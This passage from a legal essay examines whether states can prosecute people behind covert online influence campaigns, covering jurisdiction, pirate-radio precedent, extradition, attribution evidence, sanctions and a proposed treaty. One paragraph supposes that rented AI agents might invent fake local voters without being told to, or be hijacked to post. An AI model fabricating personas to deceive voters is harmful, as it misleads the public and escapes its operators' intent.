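The case for universal jurisdiction is much weaker on place, because the people who run a campaign are in some state's territory, as are their servers, the companies that host their accounts and the readers they hope to deceive. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, quotes the *Tallinn Manual*'s rule that a state has authority over the "cyber infrastructure, persons, and cyber activities located within its territory". According to Roguski's *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, UN government experts confirmed states' jurisdiction over such infrastructure in 2013. Moving the servers offshore would change little, because the manual's first edition, as summarised in yg.ht's *95 rules of cyber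 warfare tallinn manual*, puts equipment on ships and satellites under the jurisdiction of the state where they are flagged or registered.

The data-hosting company HavenCo tried to operate outside every state's territory. In 1967 Roy Bates, a former pirate radio operator, occupied a British wartime gun platform in the North Sea and called it the Principality of Sealand. A British court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform stood outside territorial waters (Grimmelmann, 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*), but in 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 miles, which takes in the platform. Two Americans opened HavenCo there in 2000 for gamblers and dissidents who wanted their files out of governments' reach. *Why data havens don't work* (Social Media Collective, 2012) gives Grimmelmann's explanation that it failed "not from too much law, but too little".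 A family on a platform could not offer customers the dependable legal protection of an ordinary state.

Even if cyberspace were like the high seas, states would not have universal jurisdiction over it. A ship on the high seas normally comes under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and piracy is one of very few exceptions. In 1998 Darrel Menthe proposed, by analogy with the high seas, Antarctica and outer space, that people in cyberspace should answer to the state of their nationality. Under that rule, Russia would try the staff of the Social Design Agency. Parker rejects Menthe's proposal for criminal cases.

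Parker's own examples suggest that the main obstacle is getting custody of the suspect. In 2000 the Love Bug, an email virus from the Philippines, infected the systems of the US government and the British Parliament and caused some ten billion dollars of damage. No court tried its author, Onel de Guzman, because the Philippines had no law against what he did. In 2021 hackers in Russia forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, and Russia did not hand them over. The United States had a strong territorial claim in both cases, since much of the damage happened there, but it did not have the suspects. Universal jurisdiction would have made a difference only if the suspects had travelled to a country that was willing to try them but not to extradite them.

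Rho concedes a related difference, that a pirate gave up the protection of any government, while de Guzman avoided prison by staying under the protection of his own. She also doubts that "cyberspace" is as clear a term as "the high seas", since it can mean either the network's equipment or the community of people and data on it.

The proposals would not cover most influence operations in any case. Parker's proposed crime covers only penetrating, destroying or damaging a computer network, which a firm does not do by opening false accounts.

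### Pirate radio and article 109

Governments once agreed to let many states prosecute people for what they published from outside any territory. In the late 1950s, most European broadcasting was a state monopoly with no advertising and little pop music. Entrepreneurs put transmitters on ships and abandoned gun towers just outside territorial waters. In *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, Robertson (1982) counts as many as eleven stations in the mid-1960s, and a survey commissioned by Radio Caroline estimated that the leading ones had more than eight million listeners. Governments complained of interference with other signals, but Robertson thinks they mainly feared losing their monopolies.

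No government seriously proposed to treat the broadcasters as pirates in law, though newspapers called them that. Governments instead used their ordinary powers over people on their own soil. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden passed similar laws in 1962. Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament, notes that these laws punished people who financed the stations, gave them technical help or made programmes for them. In 1965 a European agreement committed its members to prosecute their own nationals, and anyone on their territory, for supplying the ships or selling advertising for them. Britain passed its law in 1967, and the stations lost their supplies and their income.

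Pirate radio had nearly disappeared, but the governments that had suffered from it then asked for more power. In 1974 nine members of the European Economic Community proposed what became article 109 of the law of the sea convention. The proposal met no opposition, and Robertson found only two brief mentions of it in the official debates. IMOA's *Section 1. General Provisions* reproduces the article, which lists five kinds of state that may prosecute someone for unauthorised broadcasting from the high seas.

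| State that may prosecute | Nearest online equivalent |
|---|---|
| The state whose flag the ship flies | The state where the campaign's server stands |
| The state where the installation is registered | The state where the hosting company is registered |
| The state of which the person is a national | The same |
| Any state where people can receive the broadcasts | Every state with an internet connection |
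| Any state where authorised radio communication suffers interference | A state whose election website the campaign knocks offline |

A state on the list may also board the ship on the high seas, arrest the broadcasters and seize their equipment. This falls short of universal jurisdiction, because every state on the list has some link to the broadcast. Guilfoyle (2009), in *Unauthorised broadcasting on the high seas*, still calls it the most unusual criminal jurisdiction in the convention. Robertson considered it "overkill", since the measures on land had worked. He suggests that some governments may have accepted the article because they were troubled by foreign propaganda broadcasts and saw a chance to establish that these were unlawful.

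The reception rule would help prosecutors in State D, whose voters the campaign targeted, because they could try the employee without proving that his posts had any effect. But a radio signal fades with distance, so only a limited number of countries could claim jurisdiction over a ship broadcasting from the North Sea, whereas distance doesn't limit who can open a web page. Parker describes *Maritz v. Cybergold* (1996), in which an American federal court held a company subject to Missouri law partly because people in Missouri could open its website. Parker, borrowing Menthe's phrase, calls the result of such reasoning "jurisdictional bedlam". Under a reception rule, State E could also claim jurisdiction over the employee, and so could any government that wanted to try the editor of an exile newspaper claim jurisdiction over that editor.

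Limiting jurisdiction to the states whose public a campaign addresses would still leave State E without a claim. It would give State D nothing new if D's courts already accept jurisdiction based on effects. Any rule narrow enough to stop every government from trying every editor would also exclude E.

Article 109 also spares courts from judging what anyone said, which an online rule would not. The offence is broadcasting to the public from the high seas contrary to international regulations, whether the programme is pop music or propaganda. Members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, banned broadcasting stations on ships outside national territory in 1959, and the American government relied on that ban when it sued a ship-based broadcaster in *United States v. Weiner* (1988). No such regulation forbids people to publish online without permission,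 and adopting one would mean licensing speech.

A transmitter on land usually comes under the jurisdiction of the state where it stands. In the 1980s, a station on the Pizzo Groppera, a mountain in Italy, aimed its programmes at Switzerland, and Switzerland banned a local cable cooperative from retransmitting them. In *Groppera Radio AG v. Switzerland* (1990), reproduced by the human rights institute IHRDA, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the station came under Italian jurisdiction and the retransmission under Swiss. Switzerland could regulate its own cable companies without prosecuting the broadcasters in Italy.

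### Arrest, extradition and trial in absence

A warship that seizes a pirate ship under article 105 can arrest the suspects on board at the same time, but police who want to arrest an influence firm's staff abroad must wait for them to travel or ask another government to hand them over.

Suspects sometimes travel. In 2016 Czech police arrested the Russian hacker Yevgeniy Nikulin in Prague at the request of the United States. Russia then also requested his extradition, over a much smaller theft. The Czech government sent him to the United States in 2018, and a jury convicted him two years later. The case did not require universal jurisdiction, because the hacked companies were American and hacking was a crime in both countries.

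An influence operation would be harder to handle this way. Interpol, the international police organisation, can circulate a request to find and detain a suspect, but its constitution bars it from political matters, and each member decides what effect the request has. Extradition treaties also usually require the act to be a crime in both states. Releasing the Love Bug virus was not a crime in the Philippines, which dropped all charges against de Guzman. Rho compares his case with that of David Smith, an American who received 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine for releasing a similar virus, Melissa.

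Cybercrime laws are now much more common, and Wang (2024), in *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime*, reports that 156 countries have them. Wang doubts that a universal formula would succeed, because states do not agree on the basic rules for cyberspace. Many existing cybercrime laws would not cover someone who opens false accounts without hacking anything. If State D asked State E to extradite the employee, a judge in E would have to decide whether his work would have been a crime there. The request could also fail because many countries, including Russia and China, do not extradite their own citizens, and because many treaties exclude political offences. A defence lawyer would surely raise that exception in a case about an election. These rules also protect dissidents from the governments they have fled.

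The requirement that the act be a crime in both states means that universal jurisdiction would rarely be needed. E can normally try the employee only if its own law covers what he did. If both states' laws cover it, E can usually send him to D, where the deceived voters and most of the witnesses are. E would need to hold its own trial only if D did not want to try him, or if E's courts refused to send him, perhaps because they doubted that he would get a fair trial.

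A state that cannot take a suspect into custody may consider trying him in his absence. Article 14 of the ICCPR gives the accused the right to be present. The Human Rights Committee accepts some trials in the defendant's absence if the state has properly notified him and he stays away, and the European Court of Human Rights generally requires a fresh trial for someone who did not know about the first. American law is stricter. Parker notes that the Constitution requires the defendant's presence, and federal courts may not begin a criminal trial without him.

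Such a trial can still establish facts in public. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence for their part in shooting down Flight MH17, which killed 298 people. Nobody went to prison, but the families received a reasoned judgment based on evidence the court had tested. The Netherlands had an obvious link to the crime because most of the victims were Dutch.

Trial in absence would be dangerous if combined with universal jurisdiction, because a government could convict any foreigner without catching him. In 2023 a Moscow court sentenced Marina Ovsyannikova, a former state television journalist living in France, to eight and a half years in prison for spreading false information about the Russian army. Russia could at least base its jurisdiction on her citizenship. If false information were a universal crime, any government friendly to Russia could convict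 her as well. Many countries require the suspect to be present before a universal jurisdiction trial starts. That rule is worth keeping, even though it would protect propagandists who stay at home.

### Linking an account to a person

Catching suspects in the act saves the police from having to work out who was there, but it does not guarantee a conviction. An Indian court acquitted the hijackers of the *Alondra Rainbow*, for example. Online, as Rho explains, investigators must first trace the activity to its origin in the network and then match that origin to a person. The Melissa virus first appeared through a stolen America Online account whose owner had nothing to do with it. The company's records helped the police find the connection that Smith had used in New Jersey.

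Parker writes that attribution necessarily relies on inference. He cites a guide by American intelligence agencies that separates the place an operation came from, the device or false identity behind it, and the person or organisation that directed it. A government may need to identify only the organisation to impose sanctions, but a criminal court needs a named person and proof of what that person did and knew.

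| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Platform records, such as login times and network addresses | That one team ran a group of accounts, and sometimes from which city | Who was typing, especially if the team hid its location or bought the accounts |
| AI company records, such as prompts and payment details | What a user asked for, when, and often why | The user's real name, and whether anyone published the result |
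| Language errors and working hours | A likely region or time zone | Who the operator was; a careful team can also fake these signs |
| Bank records | That a client paid the firm | What the client paid for |
| Leaked company files | Job titles, orders and reports to clients | Whether someone altered the files, unless other records or a witness confirm them |
| A seized phone or laptop | Which accounts its owner could use | Who gave the orders, unless the messages survive |
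| Testimony from a colleague | Who did what, and who knew the purpose | Whether the witness is shifting the blame |

AI companies' records are a new source of evidence and could be especially useful to a prosecutor, because operators tell a chatbot what they want it to do. But the Russian operators who used ChatGPT to report to their superiors exaggerated their successes, so such records are better evidence of what operators intended than of what they achieved. OpenAI's case reports also often identify a country or a network but not the people behind the accounts. Prosecutors have even less evidence from the Iranian and Chinese campaigns that used open models, because an operator can run such a model on his own machines, where no outside company keeps the prompts.

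State E would also have to obtain the records. Many of the companies are American, and American law generally forbids them to give the content of users' messages directly to foreign police. Most foreign prosecutors have to request it through the American government, and an American judge must then find probable cause. The process can take months. Britain and Australia have agreements that let them ask the companies directly.

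The law is unsettled on whether police may instead fetch data from a foreign server themselves. In a position paper on CCDCOE's site, Canada argues that remote activity with negligible effects abroad does not count as enforcing its law there. The Czech Republic, in a paper on the same site, claims exclusive jurisdiction over information systems on its territory, which seems hard to reconcile with foreign police searching them.

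Intelligence agencies may know who ordered a campaign but be unable to say so in court. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Concord Management and Consulting, a Russian company accused of funding the Internet Research Agency. None of Concord's managers came to the United States, but its American lawyers demanded to see the evidence. Prosecutors later said someone had posted altered copies of the case material online to discredit the investigation. They dropped the charges against Concord in March 2020, shortly before the trial, partly to avoid exposing sensitive information. An intelligence service that would not risk exposing its sources in its own country's courts is unlikely to do so in State E's.

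AI agents make it harder to prove what a person knew. Suppose a client pays a firm to raise a candidate's standing, and the firm rents agents from another company to do the work. If the agents invent local voters without being told to, prosecutors would have to show that the client or the firm intended this, or at least knew it would probably happen. A company that designed its agents to run false accounts would be easier to convict than a customer who bought "online promotion". Hackers can also take over someone's agent and post through it, so tracing posts to a person's agent would not prove that the person was directing it.

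The agent's log may help, because it can record every instruction and action in more detail than a human team would write down. But whoever runs the agent usually controls whether a log is kept and can delete it. A prosecutor may then have thousands of posts that clearly came from one system but no proof of who started it.

The one advantage the police at State E's airport would have is the employee's phone. If the campaign's accounts were open on it, the phone would link him to the campaign more firmly than most company reports could. The rest of the evidence would be abroad, with his employer's files in State A, the official who ordered the campaign in State B, and the AI model's records in State C. The governments of A and B would have little reason to cooperate. State D, whose voters the campaign deceived, would have strong reason to, but it would probably rather try him itself.

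## Prosecution, sanctions and treaties that do without universal jurisdiction

Countries in State D's position already act against covert campaigns without any new rule on jurisdiction. They charge the people responsible under domestic law, usually because the campaign had effects on their territory, and they impose sanctions on people they cannot arrest.

### American charges since 2018

American prosecutors charged 13 Russians in 2018 over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, but none has stood trial. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman accused of paying for the campaign, died in a plane crash in Russia in 2023. Prosecutors dropped the case against his company Concord in 2020, partly to protect sensitive information. They also told the court that a conviction would bring no meaningful punishment because the company had no presence in the United States.

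Prosecutors had stronger offences to charge over the Iranian emails that threatened Democratic voters in 2020. In 2021 they charged two Iranians with voter intimidation and with computer crimes, since the men had allegedly also taken voters' data from a state election website. The government offered a reward of up to $10 million for information about them, but neither was in custody.

In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* announced charges against Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, employees of RT, Russia's state-controlled broadcaster. They allegedly spent nearly $10 million on a Tennessee company that published thousands of videos. The indictment alleges that they moved the money through foreign shell companies and used fake personas. The case involved no hacking or threats, and the commentators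 in the videos were real people speaking under their own names. Prosecutors said the company's founders knew where the money came from and helped deceive two of the commentators about it.

The charges were conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to break the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the attorney general. The alleged crime was hiding the client, so prosecutors did not have to show any video was false. Courthouse News reported that the two defendants faced up to 25 years in prison and were still at large.

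That same week the government seized 32 internet domains that it linked to Doppelgänger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, the campaign also used AI-generated content, influencers and paid advertisements. The seizure relied on money laundering law and on trademark law, which protects the names of the newspapers the sites imitated. A judge can approve a seizure on probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and no defendant has to be in court. But an operator who loses a domain can cheaply register another.

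Most of the people American courts try are Americans. In September 2024 a jury in Tampa convicted four activists of conspiring to act as Russian agents without notifying the government, but it acquitted three of them of actually doing so. Those three received probation. Prosecutors also charged Aleksandr Ionov, the Russian accused of directing them, but he remained in Russia.

Even the targeted state may lose interest in such cases. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agent laws only for conduct similar to traditional espionage. She also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

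### Foreign interference offences elsewhere

Some governments have created offences specifically for foreign influence operations. The foreign interference offence in Britain's *National Security Act 2023* applies to conduct anywhere in the world, and a person can commit it by being reckless about the effect of their conduct.

Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, noted in a December 2025 report that the offence can cover conduct that is not a crime in the country where it took place. It could cover an electrician at a foreign government's troll farm, if he knows or believes that the farm will produce disinformation and intends to help it influence Britain. It could also cover digital marketers who run deceptive campaigns and deliberately ignore a state's involvement. If State D had a law like this, it could charge the employee even though his work was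 lawful in State A.

Hall also finds a gap in the Act, because a campaign that merely makes people trust institutions less has no "interference effect". He gives the example of Doppelgänger, which reportedly spread false stories about the royal family. Prosecutors would have to prove a further aim, such as persuading voters to stay at home.

In other respects, Hall thinks the offence reaches too far. A journalist or charity with foreign funding that uses deception to expose a corrupt official could satisfy every element. He is fairly confident that prosecutors would not bring such a case, but he worries that editors and trustees will avoid legitimate work for fear of an investigation.

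In May 2026, a London jury convicted Bill Yuen, who worked at Hong Kong's trade office in London, and Peter Wai, a former Border Force officer, of assisting a foreign intelligence service under the 2023 Act. The jury could not agree on foreign interference. The CPS, Britain's prosecution service, said the men had gathered information on Hong Kong dissidents living in Britain, including their addresses and cars. Both went to prison (Counter Terrorism Policing, *Two men jailed for Hong Kong spying offences*). The judge had no sentencing guidelines for the offences and drew on comparable cases (Cheema Grubb, 2026, *R v Yuen and Wai Sentencing Remarks*).

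Australia has obtained convictions for foreign interference itself. *First criminal prosecution of foreign interference*, from the federal prosecution service (CDPP), identifies Di Sanh Duong as the first person convicted under a 2018 reform. He had arranged a hospital donation to cultivate a government minister on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. In March 2026 a Sydney court found Alexander Csergo, a marketing executive, guilty of reckless foreign interference. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that he had taken cash in Shanghai from suspected Chinese agents for reports on subjects such as Australia's nuclear submarine partnership. Both cases involved personal contacts rather than false online accounts, and police could arrest both men in Australia.

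Prosecutors can also use older offences, such as bribery, against influence operations. In November 2025 a British court sentenced Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament, to ten and a half years in prison for taking bribes to make pro-Russian statements.

The Council of Europe experts listed Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Norway as countries with separate offences of foreign interference. Belgium punishes people who use illegal methods to influence democratic decisions for a foreign state. The experts warned that differences between such definitions can complicate extradition and the exchange of evidence. State D would face this difficulty if it asked State E to extradite the employee.

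### Sanctions

Sanctions reach people whom no police force can arrest. EU member governments unanimously agree on a list of names. The EU then freezes any assets those people hold there, forbids anyone in the EU to give them money or other resources, and generally bans them from entering.

The November 2026 list that covers the Social Design Agency also names six pro-Kremlin commentators. Martin notes that Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the agency's 24 listed employees. The new listing has practical effects similar to those of the agency's earlier EU listing, but the newer rules also allow the EU to ban transactions involving servers and network equipment.

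Sanctions may do little more than restrict holiday travel for a system administrator in Moscow who has no European bank account. Earlier EU and British sanctions did not stop the agency from running the campaigns in Armenia and Israel that The Insider exposed in 2026. Sanctions probably hurt a sanctioned firm's suppliers more, because a European company that hosts the firm's websites or handles its payments risks prosecution at home. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make serious breaches of sanctions a crime, and jurisdiction over those prosecutions rests on territory or nationality.

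Governments need less evidence for sanctions than for a conviction. Under Britain's 2018 sanctions law, a minister must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is involved in the activity concerned. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kadi* in 2013 that a sanctions listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis", which press reports and other public material can help to provide.

Britain took the idea further in 2026. The UK government's *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a power to designate bodies that carry out hostile activity, much as ministers ban terrorist groups. People who support or profit from a designated body commit an offence. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* explains that the minister must reasonably believe that the body is or has been involved in hostile activity and consider designation necessary.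 Someone who works with a firm could thus be prosecuted on the basis of a minister's belief about it.

The main objection to sanctions is that the penalty comes before any hearing. People usually learn they are on the list once their assets are frozen, and must then sue to be removed. Some succeed, as in 2023, when the EU's General Court annulled the listing of Prigozhin's mother, Violetta Prigozhina, because her family tie to him was not enough to justify it.

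The objection is strongest when governments sanction people for what they say. In 2022 Britain sanctioned Graham Phillips, a British video blogger who made pro-Russian films in occupied Ukraine, and in 2024 the High Court rejected his argument that this violated his freedom of expression. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss army colonel living in Brussels, calling him a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda. Sanctions on the agency's staff, who worked on false newspapers, are easier to defend than sanctions on commentators who, like these two men, speak under their own names. November's list includes both groups.

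### The invented case, state by state

| State | Basis for trying the employee | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the firm works | Territory | A may have no suitable law, or may want the firm's business | No trial |
| B, whose official ordered the campaign | Territory, if he helped commit an offence there | B wanted the campaign | No trial |
| C, where the AI model runs | Territory, though the link is weak | Using a model to write posts is probably no crime there | The AI company closes the accounts, and C may share its records |
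| D, whose voters the campaign targeted | Effects on its territory, and perhaps the protective principle | He is in E, where his work may not be a crime | Charges and sanctions, with a trial only if E extradites him |
| E, where police stopped him | Universal jurisdiction only | The crime is not on the accepted list | E extradites him to D or lets him go |

If his home state is a sixth country, it could also try him as its citizen. States A to D all have a link to the campaign, so only State E would need universal jurisdiction. An offence that D and E had both adopted would help D more than a wider rule on jurisdiction, because it would remove the main obstacle to extradition.

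### A narrow treaty

A treaty could supply that offence and still give E something to do if extradition failed. It would need only a few main provisions:

1. Members would punish anyone who impersonates an election authority to mislead voters in another country, as part of an organised campaign to stop them from voting.
2. A member that finds a suspect on its territory would have to extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors, as under the hijacking convention.
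3. The targeted state would come first. E would have to notify D, and its own prosecutors would take over only if D did not request the suspect within a fixed time or if E's courts refused to send him.
4. E could not refuse extradition by calling the offence political, but it would have to refuse if there were good reason to think that D wanted to punish him for his opinions, religion or ethnicity.

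The last provision needs both parts, because the usual exception for political offences could block nearly every request, but removing it entirely would expose dissidents. The 1997 UN convention on terrorist bombings has similar rules, but it allows states to refuse persecutory requests without requiring them to.

The UN cybercrime treaty would only allow E to try a foreign suspect, while this treaty would oblige E to act. That obligation would still rest on the members' consent and not on universal jurisdiction. This treaty would not cover the employee if he had only posed as a local voter.

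#### If the sponsors stay out

Governments that run covert campaigns, or that host firms like the employee's, would probably not join the treaty. Their absence matters less if E extradites him to D, because D's claim rests on what happened to its own voters and does not depend on A's or B's consent. It matters more if E tries him itself, because A could object that it never agreed to let E try its citizens, and the law on that objection is unsettled. Giving D priority keeps the number of disputed trials small.

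Which countries joined would matter more than how many. Since the EU closed its airspace to Russian airlines in 2022, many Russians have travelled abroad through Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. A treaty that only EU members and their close allies joined would mostly cover airports that a Russian firm's staff already avoid. Turkey and the Emirates have profitable ties with Russia and little reason to arrest its contractors.

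E would also take a risk over another country's election. Russia arrested the American reporter Evan Gershkovich in 2023 and released him in the 2024 exchange that returned Vadim Krasikov to Moscow. A government with no stake in D's vote might reasonably worry that its own citizens abroad could be arrested in the same way, and might prefer to send the employee out of the country.

#### Exiled critics

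Some governments already pursue their critics across borders. The CPS said that Hong Kong's authorities had offered up to £100,000 for information about pro-democracy campaigners abroad or for their capture. Newswav's *Hong Kong convicts activist’s father in landmark security case* reports that a Hong Kong court convicted the father of Anna Kwok, an exile with a bounty on her, in a case involving money. In November 2026 a London court found two Iranian men guilty of spying for Tehran on journalists at a Persian-language broadcaster, according to ABC News' *London court finds 2 Iranian men guilty of spying for Tehran* (2026).

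Such governments would welcome a treaty built on a broad offence like Britain's. Hong Kong's 2024 security law contains an offence of external interference that, like Britain's, relies on improper means such as misrepresentation and carries up to 14 years in prison. If the treaty adopted that definition, Hong Kong could ask any member to arrest an exiled campaigner who had used a false name.

A narrow offence blocks that request but does not stop a state from making a false accusation. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, when he landed in Bangkok. Bahrain wanted him for vandalising a police station, which is a crime almost everywhere. He said he had been playing in a televised match at the time. Thailand held him for more than two months before Bahrain withdrew its request.

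The priority for the targeted state is the most dangerous provision here. A ruling party that considers an exile newspaper a foreign influence operation will also consider itself the target, so the treaty would give the first claim on the editor to the government he fled. One remedy is to exclude anyone who is or has ever been a citizen of the requesting state. The exclusion covers former citizens because governments can take citizenship away, as Nicaragua did to more than 300 opponents in February 2023. Members could also promise never to return recognised refugees to the country they fled, and judges in E could require evidence before approving extradition.

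These limits would let some guilty people escape, including a citizen of D who moved abroad and ran a false electoral commission from there. That seems acceptable, since D's ordinary extradition treaties would still apply to him. The limits would not help an exile in a country whose judges obey the government, but that person is already in danger without the treaty.

### What the Council of Europe is drafting

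The closest existing project is the Council of Europe's work on foreign information manipulation. Before the ministers met in May 2026, the Council's *Building resilience to disinformation and foreign information manipulation and interference* described the planned instrument as one "in the field of criminal law". The ministers' decision dropped that phrase and mentioned a possible framework convention, a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves each government to decide how to carry them out. Council officials had told delegates in March that they preferred this type of treaty.

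One advantage of the project over purely European sanctions is that countries outside the Council, including transit countries, could help negotiate a convention and join it. But the experts' list of possible contents mostly covers media literacy, cooperation with platforms and contact points between governments. It mentions standards or guidance on criminalising, as a last resort, organised interference directed from abroad, but does not include a duty to extradite or prosecute. This approach would also define the crime largely by foreign direction, the element that Russia's law on foreign agents made notorious.

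The experts also proposed guidance on how much evidence a government should have before publicly blaming another state for a campaign, with safeguards against wrongful or politically motivated accusations. This would help with sanctions, and governments would probably find it easier to accept than a shared definition of a crime.

No other body seems to be drafting the kind of narrow treaty sketched here. Talks on a protocol to the UN cybercrime treaty could produce new offences with worldwide reach, but the closest proposal, China's, would punish false information rather than impersonation.
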